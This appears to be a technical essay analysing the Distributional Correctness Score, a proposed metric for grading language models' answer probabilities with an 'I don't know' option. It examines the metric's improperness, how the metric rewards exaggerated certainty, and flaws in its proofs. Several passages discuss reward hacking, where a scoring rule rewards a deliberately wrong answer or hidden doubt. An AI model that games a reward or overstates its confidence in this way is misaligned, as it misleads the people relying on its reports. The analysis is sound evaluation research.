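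The part in the first brackets is the average of a threshold score. If the respondent drew one response at random according to her report, and the scorer gave l_c points for the right answer, subtracted l_w for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know", her average score would be l_c p_c − l_w P_W. Wu and colleagues use these scores with l_c = 1 and l_w = t/(1 − t) for a reader with threshold t, and Burns recommends the same values to anyone who wants a particular threshold.

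The last part, 1 − p_IDK, is the *committed mass*, the probability placed on actual answers. Burns calls it a damping factor because it pulls the score towards zero as p_IDK grows. A report that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0.

DCS uses the total probability on wrong answers and ignores how it is divided among them. A respondent with 40% on Jupiter and 60% on Saturn therefore gets the same score as one with 40% on Jupiter and 20% on each of the other three planets. The score distinguishes probability placed on wrong answers from probability placed on "I don't know", but it doesn't distinguish one strong misconception from several weak ones.

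### Two reports with 40% on the right answer

Burns introduces the score with two reports on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C:

| Report | A | B | C (right) | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging toward errors | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Hedging toward abstention | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

With both loadings at 1, the scores are

hedging toward errors: (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188

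hedging toward abstention: (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116

Burns argues that a model that hedges toward errors is more dangerous where safety matters. Whether this is true depends on how someone uses the report. If the model always gives its most likely response, both reports lead to the answer C, and a user can't tell them apart. The responses differ if the model draws them at random from the report, as chatbots commonly do with the text they produce. Over 100 draws, the error-hedging report produces about 59 wrong answers and one refusal, while the abstention-hedging report produces about 21 wrong answers and 39 refusals. Both give the right answer about 40 times.

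The abstention-hedging report scores higher because its 39 points on "I don't know" don't count as errors. The damping factor then takes away more than a third of its positive score, which narrows the gap between the two reports. Without damping, it would score +0.19 and the other report −0.19 (own calculation).

### The same pair under other scores

Most of the scores discussed so far are the same for both reports. C is the most likely response in each, so both get full marks for accuracy and a ternary score of 1. The Behavioral Alignment Score is 0.40 for both if the model states 40% as its confidence in C. The log score is −0.916 for both.

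A small change would break this tie in the ternary score. In the abstention-hedging report, "I don't know" is only one percentage point behind C. Moving two points from C to "I don't know" would lower the ternary score from 1 to 0, but DCS only from 0.116 to 0.100 (own calculation).

The Brier score does separate the reports, but in the other direction. It requires a rule for handling "I don't know", and the simplest is to treat it as a fifth answer that is never right. lm-evaluation-harness, a toolkit for testing language models, also does this if someone adds the option to an ordinary multiple-choice test, because its Brier metric sums the squared errors over all the options. The error-hedging report then scores −0.529 and the abstention-hedging report −0.537 (own calculation).

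This slight preference comes from how the leftover probability is spread. Shares of 39%, 15% and 5% are more concentrated than shares of 31%, 27% and 1%, so they lower the Brier score slightly more. The meaning of the fifth option has no effect. If the error-hedging report had put the 58% it gave A and B on A alone, its Brier score would have been −0.697, well below that of the abstention-hedging report, while its DCS would still have been −0.188 (own calculation).

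A scorer could also remove "I don't know" and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. C then has 40.4% in the error-hedging report and 65.6% in the other, and both classical scores prefer hedging toward abstention:

| Score | Hedging toward errors | Hedging toward abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| Log score after rescaling | −0.906 | −0.422 |
| Brier score, "I don't know" as a fifth answer | −0.529 | −0.537 |
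| Brier score after rescaling | −0.528 | −0.186 |
| DCS | −0.188 | +0.116 |

(All rows except the last are own calculations.)

A drawback of rescaling is that a report with 1% on the right answer and 99% on "I don't know" becomes one with 100% on the right answer and gets a perfect score. DCS gives the original report a score of 0.0001.

### A difference of two squares

The formula becomes much simpler when the loadings are both 1 and the probabilities add up to 1. The committed mass is then p_c + P_W, and

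DCS = (p_c − P_W)(p_c + P_W) = p_c² − P_W²

This algebra is our own, but it makes Burns's main results easy to prove.

Each square lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only when all the probability is on the right answer, and −1 only when all of it is on wrong answers. A full abstention has p_c = P_W = 0 and scores 0. As Burns intends, full abstention therefore scores below full confidence in the right answer and above full confidence in wrong answers.

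Burns proves the bounds by a longer route, which also covers reports whose probabilities add up to less than 1. This can happen when a model gives some probability to text that is not on the list of options. If u is the probability that falls outside the list, the score is

(p_c − P_W)(p_c + P_W + u)

Probability assigned to responses outside the list counts neither as an error nor as an abstention. A report with 30% on the right answer, 10% on wrong answers and 60% on "I don't know" scores 0.08. If 50 of those 60 percentage points went to irrelevant text instead, the score would rise to 0.18 (own calculation). To make DCS reflect only the respondent's view of the question, a scorer should therefore first rescale the probabilities over the listed responses.

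With other loadings, scores range from −l_w to l_c by the same argument. Setting l_w to 9, the value for a threshold of 0.9, gives scores between −9 and 1, so DCS scores with different loadings are not directly comparable.

### Where hedged reports rank

A hedged report, which falls between the pure ones, scores higher than abstention when p_c² − P_W² is positive. This happens exactly when the report gives more probability to the right answer (p_c) than to all the wrong answers together (P_W). The abstention mass affects the size of the score but not its sign.

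| Right answer | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 |

(Own calculation.)

Under DCS, a report with 40% on the right answer and 60% on wrong ones scores lower than "I don't know", even if no single wrong answer comes close to 40%. For example, if the right answer is Jupiter, a respondent who puts 40% on it and 20% on each of three other planets gets full marks for accuracy but −0.20 under DCS.

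Burns regards this as a strength. In one of the paper's examples, one model puts 26% on the right answer, 73% on wrong ones and 1% on "I don't know", while another puts 96% on the right answer. DCS is −0.465 for the first and 0.921 for the second. Burns calls the first model's near-guess lucky and says DCS penalises it appropriately.

However, DCS measures only a lack of concentration on the right answer, not luck. A respondent who spreads her probability evenly over all the options gets the same score whichever one is right: 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten (own calculation). She hasn't claimed that any answer is likelier than the others, but with more than two options DCS treats her report as mostly wrong. To avoid the penalty, she has to express her ignorance through the "I don't know" option.

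When the abstention mass is zero, DCS with equal loadings reduces to 2p_c − 1. This is the linear score rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so it also rewards respondents for exaggerating. Burns describes DCS as "intentionally not a proper scoring rule".

### What the damping factor does

In a second way of writing the score, Burns treats a report as having two stages. The respondent first decides whether to answer at all, and then, if she does, chooses among the answers. Let m be the committed mass and b the right answer's share of it. In the abstention-hedging report, m is 0.61 and b is 0.40/0.61, or about 66%. According to Burns, DCS is roughly the quality of the answers the respondent would give, weighted by the probability that she answers. That would be

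m · (l_c b − l_w(1 − b))

But the probability of the right answer is m times b, and the formula for DCS then multiplies by m again. The correct expression is

DCS = m² · (l_c b − l_w(1 − b))

so the probability of answering enters as a square (own calculation). For the abstention-hedging report, m² is 0.372 and the quality term is 0.311, which gives 0.116 as before. With a single m, the result would have been 0.19.

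The square heavily penalizes partial abstention by a respondent who knows the answer. A model that is certain and right on half of a test's questions and fully abstains on the other half has an average DCS of 0.5. A model that puts 50% on the right answer and 50% on "I don't know" for every question averages only 0.25, although both models have the same average probabilities (own calculation). The square shrinks the penalty for errors in the same way. A model that puts 50% on wrong answers and 50% on "I don't know" for every question averages −0.25, while one that alternates between full certainty in wrong answers and full abstention averages −0.5.

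Damping isn't needed to make abstention neutral either, because a report that puts no probability on any answer already has l_c p_c − l_w P_W = 0. Damping adds an extra penalty for mixing knowledge with doubt and an extra allowance for mixing error with doubt. Someone who thinks partial doubt should shift a score only in proportion to that doubt could leave the factor out.

### Does the preference for hedging toward abstention always hold?

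Burns generalizes the lesson of the 40% pair. Suppose two reports give the right answer the same probability, between 0 and 1, and have the same total probability. If the first puts more on wrong answers than on "I don't know", and the second does the reverse, the second has the higher DCS.

This is true when the loadings are equal, and the proof uses the difference of squares. Both reports have the same p_c², so the one with less probability on wrong answers scores higher. The proof doesn't need the condition about which kind of hedging dominates within each report.

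Burns's proof covers fewer cases. It assumes that one report has the same probability on wrong answers as the other has on "I don't know", and vice versa. Many pairs don't fit this assumption, although the paper says it involves no loss of generality. For example, one report might have 40% on the right answer and 60% on wrong ones, while the other has 40% on the right answer, 20% on wrong ones and 40% on "I don't know". The result still holds for this pair, with scores of −0.20 and 0.12. It also holds when some probability falls outside the list, because moving probability from "I don't know" to wrong answers then lowers the score even faster (own calculation).

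The same proof sets both loadings to 1, again supposedly without loss of generality. This time the assumption matters. For two reports that swap their wrong and abstention masses, let d be the extra probability that the error-hedging report puts on wrong answers. The advantage of hedging toward abstention is

d · (l_w − l_c p_c)

This is always positive when the loadings are equal, since p_c is below 1. It can be negative if wrong answers have a small loading (own calculation).

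The paper's table of loadings suggests l_c = 1 and l_w = 1/9 for a threshold of 0.1. Suppose that a report with these loadings has 40% on the right answer, 10% on wrong answers and 50% on "I don't know". Its score is

(0.4 − 0.1/9) × 0.5 = 0.194

Now move 40 percentage points from "I don't know" to wrong answers:

(0.4 − 0.5/9) × 0.9 = 0.310

The only change to the report is that it contains more errors, yet its score has risen by more than half (own calculation). The added errors subtract only 0.044 points inside the first brackets, but they raise the committed mass from 0.5 to 0.9, so the credit for the right answer is reduced much less.

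Even Burns's original pair changes order when the threshold is low (own calculation, except for the row with l_w = 1):

| Threshold | l_w (with l_c = 1) | Hedging toward errors | Hedging toward abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/9 | 0.331 | 0.230 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.188 | 0.116 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.356 | −0.140 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −4.861 | −0.909 |

For any threshold below 0.25, DCS gives a higher score to the report that hedges by putting probability on wrong answers. A low threshold means that the scorer wants the respondent to risk an answer more often, which justifies a smaller penalty for errors but not a reward. The threshold score behind DCS never increases because probability has moved to a wrong answer.

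To find out when the preference is guaranteed, hold p_c fixed and move a little probability from "I don't know" to wrong answers. If the total is 1, the score changes at the rate

(l_c − l_w) p_c − 2 l_w P_W

When l_w is at least as large as l_c (and neither is zero), this rate is negative whenever the report puts any probability on wrong answers, so the result holds for every pair of reports. When l_w is smaller than l_c, the rate is positive for reports with few errors, and the result fails for some pairs (own calculation). This can happen even when the threshold isn't very low. At a threshold of 0.4, where l_w is 2/3, a report with 80% on the right answer, 15% on wrong answers and 5% on "I don't know" scores 0.665. Swapping the 15% and the 5% lowers the score to 0.652.

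### The restriction on the loadings

However, the definition requires l_c to be at least as large as l_w, so only equal loadings both satisfy it and guarantee the preference for hedging toward abstention.

The paper's table violates its own restriction. It fixes l_c at 1 and gives l_w as 3/2, 7/3, 4 and 9 for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying both loadings by the same number can't fix this, because the threshold, l_w/(l_c + l_w), depends only on their ratio, and any threshold above one half requires l_w to be larger than l_c. Burns also recommends testing models with l_w much larger than l_c to represent high stakes, so the restriction looks like a mistake.

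Dropping it would allow the strict thresholds that matter most in fields like medicine, and the preference for hedging toward abstention would hold at all of them. But a different problem appears. With l_w = 9, a report with 10% on wrong answers and 90% on "I don't know" scores

(0 − 0.9) × 0.1 = −0.09

If 40 points move from "I don't know" to the *right* answer, the score becomes

(0.4 − 0.9) × 0.5 = −0.25

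The second report puts more probability on the right answer than the first and no more on wrong answers, yet it scores lower (own calculation). Ranking both below silence is reasonable at this threshold, since four-to-one odds on the right answer fall short of the nine-to-one the scorer requires. Ranking the second report last is harder to defend. The damping factor is again responsible, because adding probability to the right answer also makes more of the penalty for existing errors count.

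The table shows what can happen to the score when probability moves out of "I don't know" (own calculation, for positive loadings and probabilities that add up to 1):

| Loadings | Moving it to wrong answers | Moving it to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| l_w smaller than l_c | Can raise the score | Always raises it |
| l_w equal to l_c | Always lowers it | Always raises it |
| l_w larger than l_c | Always lowers it | Can lower the score |

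Only equal loadings, which correspond to a threshold of one half, give sensible results in both columns. A scorer who needs another threshold could drop the damping factor and use l_c p_c − l_w P_W. Each point of probability on the right answer then always adds l_c, each point on a wrong answer subtracts l_w, and every report's score keeps the same sign as under DCS.

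## Which report earns the most under the Distributional Correctness Score

Dropping the damping factor would make DCS rank hedged reports more sensibly. But a respondent who wants the highest expected score has no reason to hedge, with or without the factor.

### The best report for a given belief

Let qᵢ be the respondent's belief in answer i and rᵢ the probability that her report gives it. The committed mass m is the sum of the rᵢ, and the remaining 1 − m goes to "I don't know". If answer i is true, the report has rᵢ on the right answer and m − rᵢ on wrong ones, so it scores

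m · (l_c rᵢ − l_w(m − rᵢ)) = m · ((l_c + l_w) rᵢ − l_w m)

Weighting these scores by her belief gives her expected score:

E(r; q) = m · ((l_c + l_w) Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ − l_w m)

Now hold m fixed and ask how she should divide it among the answers. Only the sum Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ depends on the division, and a point of probability on answer i adds to it in proportion to qᵢ. She should therefore put all of m on the answer she considers likeliest. If q_max is her belief in that answer, the best expected score for a given m is

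m² · ((l_c + l_w) q_max − l_w)

In my own derivation, her belief fixes the sign of the bracket, and m only scales it. If the bracket is positive, she should make m as large as possible by putting all the probability on the likeliest answer. If it is negative, she should make m zero by abstaining fully. The sign changes when q_max equals l_w/(l_c + l_w), the threshold that Burns gives.

A hedge can never beat the best report, but it can tie with it when two answers share first place or when her belief is exactly at the threshold. Removing the damping factor changes m² to m but leaves the best report the same.

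With equal loadings, the threshold is one half. Here are the expected scores of five reports for two different beliefs (own calculation):

| Report | Belief 70/30 | Belief 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest probabilities, nothing on "I don't know" | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Point mass on the likeliest answer | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Half on the likeliest answer, half on "I don't know" | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Honest proportions, half on "I don't know" | 0.04 | −0.08 |
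| Full abstention | 0 | 0 |

With a 70/30 belief, the honest report scores 0.40 if the likelier answer is right and −0.40 if it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16. A point mass on the likelier answer scores 1 or −1 and averages 0.40, so the respondent more than doubles her expected score by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

With the 40/30/30 belief, she should abstain. If she had to commit to an answer, she would still do better to exaggerate, because the point mass loses 0.20 on average and the honest report loses 0.32. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make exaggeration her best option, because the point mass would have an expected score of 0.20, the honest report 0.12 and abstention still 0.

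### What the score encourages

DCS gives the respondent an incentive to choose the answer she thinks is most likely when her confidence is above the threshold, and to abstain otherwise.

DCS also avoids the fault described earlier in the log-score reward, where a deliberately wrong answer can earn a higher reward than the model's best attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Under DCS, a respondent's highest expected score is the larger of zero and (l_c + l_w) q_max − l_w. This score never falls as her belief in the most likely answer rises, so she has no reason to prefer a worse answer.

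However, DCS isn't proper for beliefs. Above the threshold, every respondent earns the most by reporting a point mass, so the scorer can't tell how sure she was. Burns criticises the error penalties in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for treating all responses on the same side of the threshold identically. DCS has the same limitation once respondents try to maximise it. Nobody then hedges, so its distinction between hedging toward errors and hedging toward abstention no longer matters.

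Although Burns doesn't intend DCS to be proper, he writes in the abstract that it "incentivises models to express genuine uncertainty rather than guessing". This is true only below the threshold, where DCS rewards a respondent for saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Above the threshold, it rewards her for hiding whatever doubt remains. DCS never rewards her for expressing partial uncertainty, whatever her belief, though the word "distributional" might lead a reader to expect that it would.

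Training can produce the same exaggeration without any deliberate strategy. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options and considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when all the probability is on one option, so this reward trains the model to choose the right answer but not to give accurate probabilities. *SanSi* corrects this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer from the reward. On average, training then follows the Brier score. Without abstention, DCS with equal loadings is the linear score on a different scale, so it has the same effect as the uncorrected reward.

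*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general way to repair an improper score. The scorer takes the stated probabilities, works out which report would earn the most for someone who believed them, and scores that report instead. The respondent then gains nothing by exaggerating, because the scorer already makes any exaggeration that would help her. In the paper's first example, this turns two improper scores for yes-or-no forecasts, one of them a penalty version of the linear score, into the ordinary right-or-wrong rule.

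To apply this to DCS, the scorer would ask for probabilities on the answers alone. If the highest probability exceeded the threshold, the respondent would get l_c for a right answer and −l_w for a wrong one. Otherwise she would get zero (own derivation). With l_c = 1, this is the threshold score. It is proper but not strictly proper, and it does not use a probability on "I don't know".

### Fixed facts and uncertain models

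Burns defends giving up properness by contrasting exam questions with forecasts. Whether it rains tomorrow may be a matter of chance, but the answer to a factual question is fixed. The "true" distribution for such a question puts 100% on the right answer, so Burns considers it meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct. On this view, an evaluation should measure trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities.

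The premise is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Jupiter has the shortest day of the four planets regardless of what anyone believes. A respondent who gives it 70% is reporting how strongly her information supports that answer. This is the belief q in the definition of properness, which doesn't mention a true distribution. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, make this explicit for weather forecasting, where one might expect chance to matter most. They assume no "true" distribution and note that anyone can check whether a score is proper before seeing any data.

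Calibration doesn't require the correct answers to be random either, because it compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right over many questions. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, but define calibration by the model's probability of answering correctly.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests stated confidence on four-choice questions. A model that guesses blindly and says it is 25% sure has an average squared error of 0.1875. If it claimed certainty in the same guesses, the average would be 0.75, because three quarters of them would be wrong (own calculation). Honestly reporting 25% gives a much lower error, even though every question has a fixed correct answer.

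Another problem with the defence is that if a point mass on the truth were the only sensible target, a report of 60% would be a mistake, and so would "I don't know". The Brier score also gives its highest mark to a point mass on the right answer, so the fact that the right answer is fixed can't explain how the Brier score differs from DCS. The two differ in how they score a respondent who doesn't know the answer. Burns's own threshold also depends on the probability that the model's most likely answer is correct, the kind of number the defence sets aside.

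A scorer may still reasonably care more about decisions than about probabilities. A hospital, for example, might want a model that answers when it is reliable and abstains otherwise, whether it reports 80% or 90% confidence. DCS does reward that behaviour, but trustworthy abstentions also require calibration, because the decision to answer depends on the model's estimated chance of being right. If a model assigns a 70% chance of being right to a group of answers of which only 40% are right, it will commit fully and average −0.20 per question, when abstaining would have earned 0.

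### The threshold proposition

Suppose a rational respondent believes that her most likely answer has probability p of being right. She can report p on that answer, 1 − p on the others and nothing on "I don't know". Burns proves that this report has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds l_w/(l_c + l_w).

The proof arrives at the threshold derived above, but one step is questionable. It calculates the report's score "assuming the answer is indeed correct", which gives (l_c + l_w)p − l_w, and compares this with zero. A respondent deciding whether to guess can't assume that she is right, so she has to include the cases in which another answer is correct.

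Suppose her belief is 60/20/10/10 and the loadings are equal. The proposition says that reporting these probabilities should beat abstention, because 60% is above one half. If the first answer is right, the report scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the second is right, it scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and if either of the last two is right, it scores −0.8. Her expected score is

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16

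so she would do better to abstain than to report honestly (own calculation). The best choice is a point mass on the first answer, which has an expected score of 0.20.

The honest report also scores that 0.20 when the first answer is right, because the expected score of a point mass, l_c p − l_w(1 − p), equals the expression in the proof. The threshold is therefore correct for a respondent who claims certainty, but the proposition describes one who reports her probabilities.

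A respondent who reports her true beliefs needs a stricter rule for when to answer. Her expected score without abstention is (l_c + l_w) Σᵢ qᵢ² − l_w, so her report beats abstention only if the sum of her squared beliefs exceeds the threshold (own derivation). This sum is never larger than q_max, and it is smaller unless all the answers she considers possible are equally likely. With four options, equal loadings and the remaining belief spread evenly over the other three, she needs to be about 68% sure of her top answer rather than 50%. With two options and a nominal threshold of 0.75, she needs to be about 85% sure.

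This affects anyone who uses the loadings to set a threshold. A model that maximises DCS will follow the chosen threshold, but one that reports its beliefs honestly will get negative scores on some questions where its confidence is above the threshold, which the scorer could mistake for recklessness.

### The information bound

In a second proposition, Burns links the highest achievable average DCS to mutual information, which here measures how much information the training data contain about the answers. If the data contain little, no model should be able to score well.

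The proof sets the probability of "I don't know" to zero, which reduces DCS with equal loadings to 2p_c − 1. The average probability on the right answer can't exceed 1 − P_e, where P_e is the error rate of the best possible guesser, so the proof's upper bound on the average score is 1 − 2P_e. The proof then connects P_e to the training data using Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of missing information.

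Setting abstention to zero is harmless when the best report is a point mass. But on questions where the model should decline, it removes the best option. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a test's questions and has no idea about the other half, each of which has four options. The best guesser gets three quarters of the unknown half wrong, so P_e is 0.375 and the bound is

1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

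Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions, gives those answers with certainty, and abstains on the rest. It scores 1 on each question it answers and 0 on each abstention, so its average is 0.5, twice the supposed maximum of 0.25 (own calculation).

The bound holds if the uncertainty is spread evenly. If the model is 62.5% sure of its likeliest answer on every question, P_e is again 0.375, but the highest average score it can get is 0.25, by answering everything. The maximum therefore depends on both the error rate and whether the errors come from a few questions the model has little chance of getting right, which it can decline, or from moderate doubt about all of them.

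A corrected bound is easy to find. On a question where the likeliest answer has probability e of being wrong, the best expected score is 1 − 2e or zero, whichever is higher. With k options, e lies between 0 and (k − 1)/k, since even a blind guess is right one time in k. Plotted against e, the best expected score bends upward, so it stays on or below the straight line from 1 at e = 0 to 0 at e = (k − 1)/k. Averaging that line over all the questions gives a maximum of

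1 − kP_e/(k − 1)

This bound (own derivation) is 0.5 for four options and an error rate of 0.375, and the model in the example reaches it. For two options it equals Burns's bound, because a respondent who picks the likelier of two answers always gives that answer at least the threshold probability of one half.

The difference is largest when the training data contain no information about the answers. The bound in the proof then becomes (2 − k)/k, which is the score for an even spread over the k options and is negative when k > 2. But a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0 on any test. The proposition still holds because it requires only that the maximum be at most zero here, but the negative values in the proof are not maximum scores. For a model with no information, the maximum is zero for any number of options, contrary to Burns's conclusion that tests with more options have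 lower maximum scores.

A negative average DCS means that the model put too much probability on wrong answers. Missing knowledge can't explain the score, because a model with no relevant information can always get zero by abstaining.

### Comparing models that did not aim for the score

We can still use an improper score to describe models that nobody optimised for it. Burns calculated DCS from the probabilities that existing models assigned to each response, so those probabilities weren't adjusted to raise the score.

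But even if nobody games the score, its ranking may not be reliable for every purpose. Bröcker and Smith argue that the case for proper scores doesn't depend on forecasters' motives. An improper score can rank a worse forecast above a better one even if both forecasters are sincere.

DCS ranks an overconfident model above a perfectly calibrated one when both choose the same answers on two-option questions and are right 70% of the time. The calibrated model always puts 70% on its chosen answer and 30% on the other, and it averages 0.16 under DCS. The overconfident model always puts 100% on its chosen answer and averages 0.40. The Brier score ranks the calibrated model higher.

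Which ranking is useful depends on how the probabilities are used. If a chatbot draws its response at random from them, the first model gives the right answer 58% of the time and the second 70%. The first does worse because it sometimes chooses the option to which it assigns a lower probability. DCS ranks the second model higher, which is correct for a user who sees only the responses. The first model is better for a user who reads the probabilities and decides how much to rely on them.

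DCS is thus reasonable for comparing unoptimised models by the responses they would produce, but it is a poor measure of how accurately they represent their own uncertainty. For example, halving a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how concentrated its output probabilities are, turns 70/30 into about 84/16 and raises the expected DCS from 0.16 to 0.28, although the model has gained no information (own calculation). A developer who compares several settings and keeps the one with the highest DCS is optimising for it, even if the score is never used as a training reward.

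One way to limit the problem is to report a proper score alongside DCS. Ravikumar recommends reporting the average threshold score with the abstention rate and a strictly proper score for the model's confidence in the answers it gives. The same combination would work for DCS. In the example above, the proper score would show that the second model, despite its lead, is more certain than is justified.

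The choice of scoring scheme also affects how models rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) graded 31 language models on multiple-choice questions with six schemes borrowed from education and compared the rankings with those from ordinary accuracy. Negative marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. Asking for a probability for every option and applying the Brier score changed the order more than rewording the accuracy prompt did. Each scheme used its own instructions, so the ranking changes reflect changes in the models' behaviour as well as in the formula. The paper concluded that no scheme is best for every purpose, but it did not test DCS.

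## Whether any score can make the probability on "I don't know" honest

A respondent who maximises DCS gains nothing by splitting her probability between an answer and "I don't know", so the score gives her no reason to report partial ignorance. Whether another formula could give her one depends on what the probability on "I don't know" is supposed to mean.

### "No valid answer" and "I lack the knowledge"

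Suppose a quiz asks which planet has the shortest day and offers only Saturn, Neptune, Mars and Earth. The answer is Jupiter, so none of the options is right. A respondent who puts 70% on "none of these" makes a claim about the question that the scorer can check. "None of these" is a fifth possible outcome, so the Brier and log scores are strictly proper over all five outcomes for the same reason they are over four.

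If "I don't know" meant "no valid answer", the Brier score would give sensible results for Burns's two reports with 40% on C. When C is right, they would still score almost the same, because probability on "I don't know" would be another error. When no answer is valid, the report with 39% on "I don't know" would score −0.557 and the other −1.309 (own calculation).

Test makers can create such questions deliberately. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, describe a small model that chooses among options listed by another program. During training, they add an abstention option to some of the questions and remove the correct answer only from those where abstaining should be right, so the option's presence doesn't reveal whether it is the answer. They train the model with a mixture of the log and Brier scores.

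Ravikumar gives another checkable case, in which a model without tools is asked for the current time in Park Forest Village. The test maker knows that the model has no clock, so refusing is correct for every model. Determining whether a model knows a particular fact is harder because the answer varies from model to model, and Ravikumar calls this an open problem for benchmark design.

Burns has this harder case in mind. If a respondent puts 39% on "I don't know" because she lacks knowledge, learning that the answer is Jupiter neither confirms nor refutes the 39%.

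### Why the score can't depend on felt ignorance

Ana has flipped a coin thousands of times, and it has landed heads about half the time. Ben has never seen the coin. Someone flips it and covers it, and both give heads a probability of 50%. Ana feels well informed and would honestly put 0% on "I don't know", while Ben would honestly put 80% there.

Let R be any report, with any amount on "I don't know", and let S(R, i) be its score when answer i is true. Its expected score is

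E(R; q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(R, i)

The sum covers only heads and tails, because the coin can't land on "I don't know". Because Ana and Ben have the same q, every report has the same expected score for both, so they have the same best reports.

Under a strictly proper score, Ana would expect her honest report to score better than Ben's, and Ben would expect the opposite. This is impossible because they calculate the same expected score for each report. That is true whatever the formula, so changing the DCS formula would not make it strictly proper.

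Ana and Ben could both still be honest under a score that is merely proper, but only if their reports had the same expected score. Geometrically, each report is a straight line that touches the curve of honest expected scores from below, and both lines would touch it at 50%. Where the curve is smooth, only one such line exists, so the two reports would have to get the same score whichever way the coin landed, and the score could not distinguish Ana's confidence from Ben's ignorance (own derivation).

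### Beliefs without a single probability

An obvious objection is that Ben doesn't believe heads has a probability of 50%, and may have no single probability for it at all. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler discuss an urn with ten balls. You know that three are red, but you don't know the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30%, but your evidence doesn't determine an exact number. The philosopher James Joyce holds that your belief should then usually be a range, whose width roughly shows how unspecific your evidence is. A range looks like a natural way to report ignorance, so a strictly proper score for ranges would get around the argument about Ana and Ben.

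Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no such score exists. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of their theorem, which says that the following assumptions can't all hold if imprecise beliefs can be rational:

- *Extensionality*: accuracy depends only on the belief and on what is true.
- *Continuity*: similar beliefs are similarly accurate.
- *Quantifiability*: a single real number measures accuracy.
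- *Admissibility*: if a person's concern for accuracy permits a belief, it also permits any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- *Strict immodesty*: a rational person's concern for accuracy permits only the belief she already has.

A weather forecast shows the conflict (own derivation). Suppose the scorer uses the single-confidence Brier score for precise forecasts and gives the forecast "50% to 70%" a score of −0.16 if it rains. A precise forecast of 60% also gets −0.16 if it rains, and −0.36 if it stays dry. The scorer must also choose the range's score for dry days. If she chooses −0.36 or less, a forecaster who honestly holds the range can do at least as well by saying 60%, whatever the weather. If she chooses more than −0.36, a forecaster who honestly believes 60% can do at least as well by reporting the range. Changing the −0.16 doesn't help, because for any score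 from −1 to 0, some precise forecast earns the same when it rains.

Philosophers disagree about which assumption to drop. Joyce would relax quantifiability, which leaves a scorer without a single number to report. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb have taken the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that a concern for accuracy can't require anyone to hold such beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves reject strict immodesty, because they find it too demanding that someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 must regard 0.901 as irrational. Without it, honesty can be one of several best policies. This is a reasonable view of rational belief, but it gives a scorer no way to make respondents reveal how wide their ranges are.

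### Drawing the probability at random

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a stronger negative result for scores on sets of probabilities. They call such a score proper if the honest set has at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in that set. They show that a proper score must be the same for all forecasts, and then offer a way around this result.

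To see why, suppose a respondent knows nothing and includes every possible distribution in her set, even certainty in each answer (own sketch). Her honest report must score at least as high as any other report, whichever answer is true. But an informed respondent must not gain by claiming total ignorance. If the informed respondent's report rules out no answer, both conditions hold only when it scores the same as total ignorance.

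This definition of properness is very demanding because honest reporting has to be best under all the probabilities at once. Singh and colleagues trace the problem to indecision. A respondent with a range may find that one report is better if the chance of rain is 50% and another is better if it is 70%, and her belief doesn't determine how to weigh the two possibilities. They propose that the person who will use the forecast should supply a rule for weighing them, such as averaging the probabilities or planning for the worst case.

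The user should announce only how she will choose a rule at random, and make the draw after receiving the report. If the respondent knew in advance that the user would take the midpoint, "50% to 70%" and "60%" would lead to the same decision and the same score. Suppose instead that the user picks a point uniformly at random along the reported range and scores it as a precise forecast. A draw of one quarter along "50% to 70%" gives 55%. If the respondent's own range is also 50% to 70%, and she resolves her uncertainty with the same draw, she evaluates that forecast using a probability of 55%. She wants the reported range to match her own at every possible draw, so she reports both ends honestly. Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of score is strictly proper when the random choice can select any of the possible weightings.

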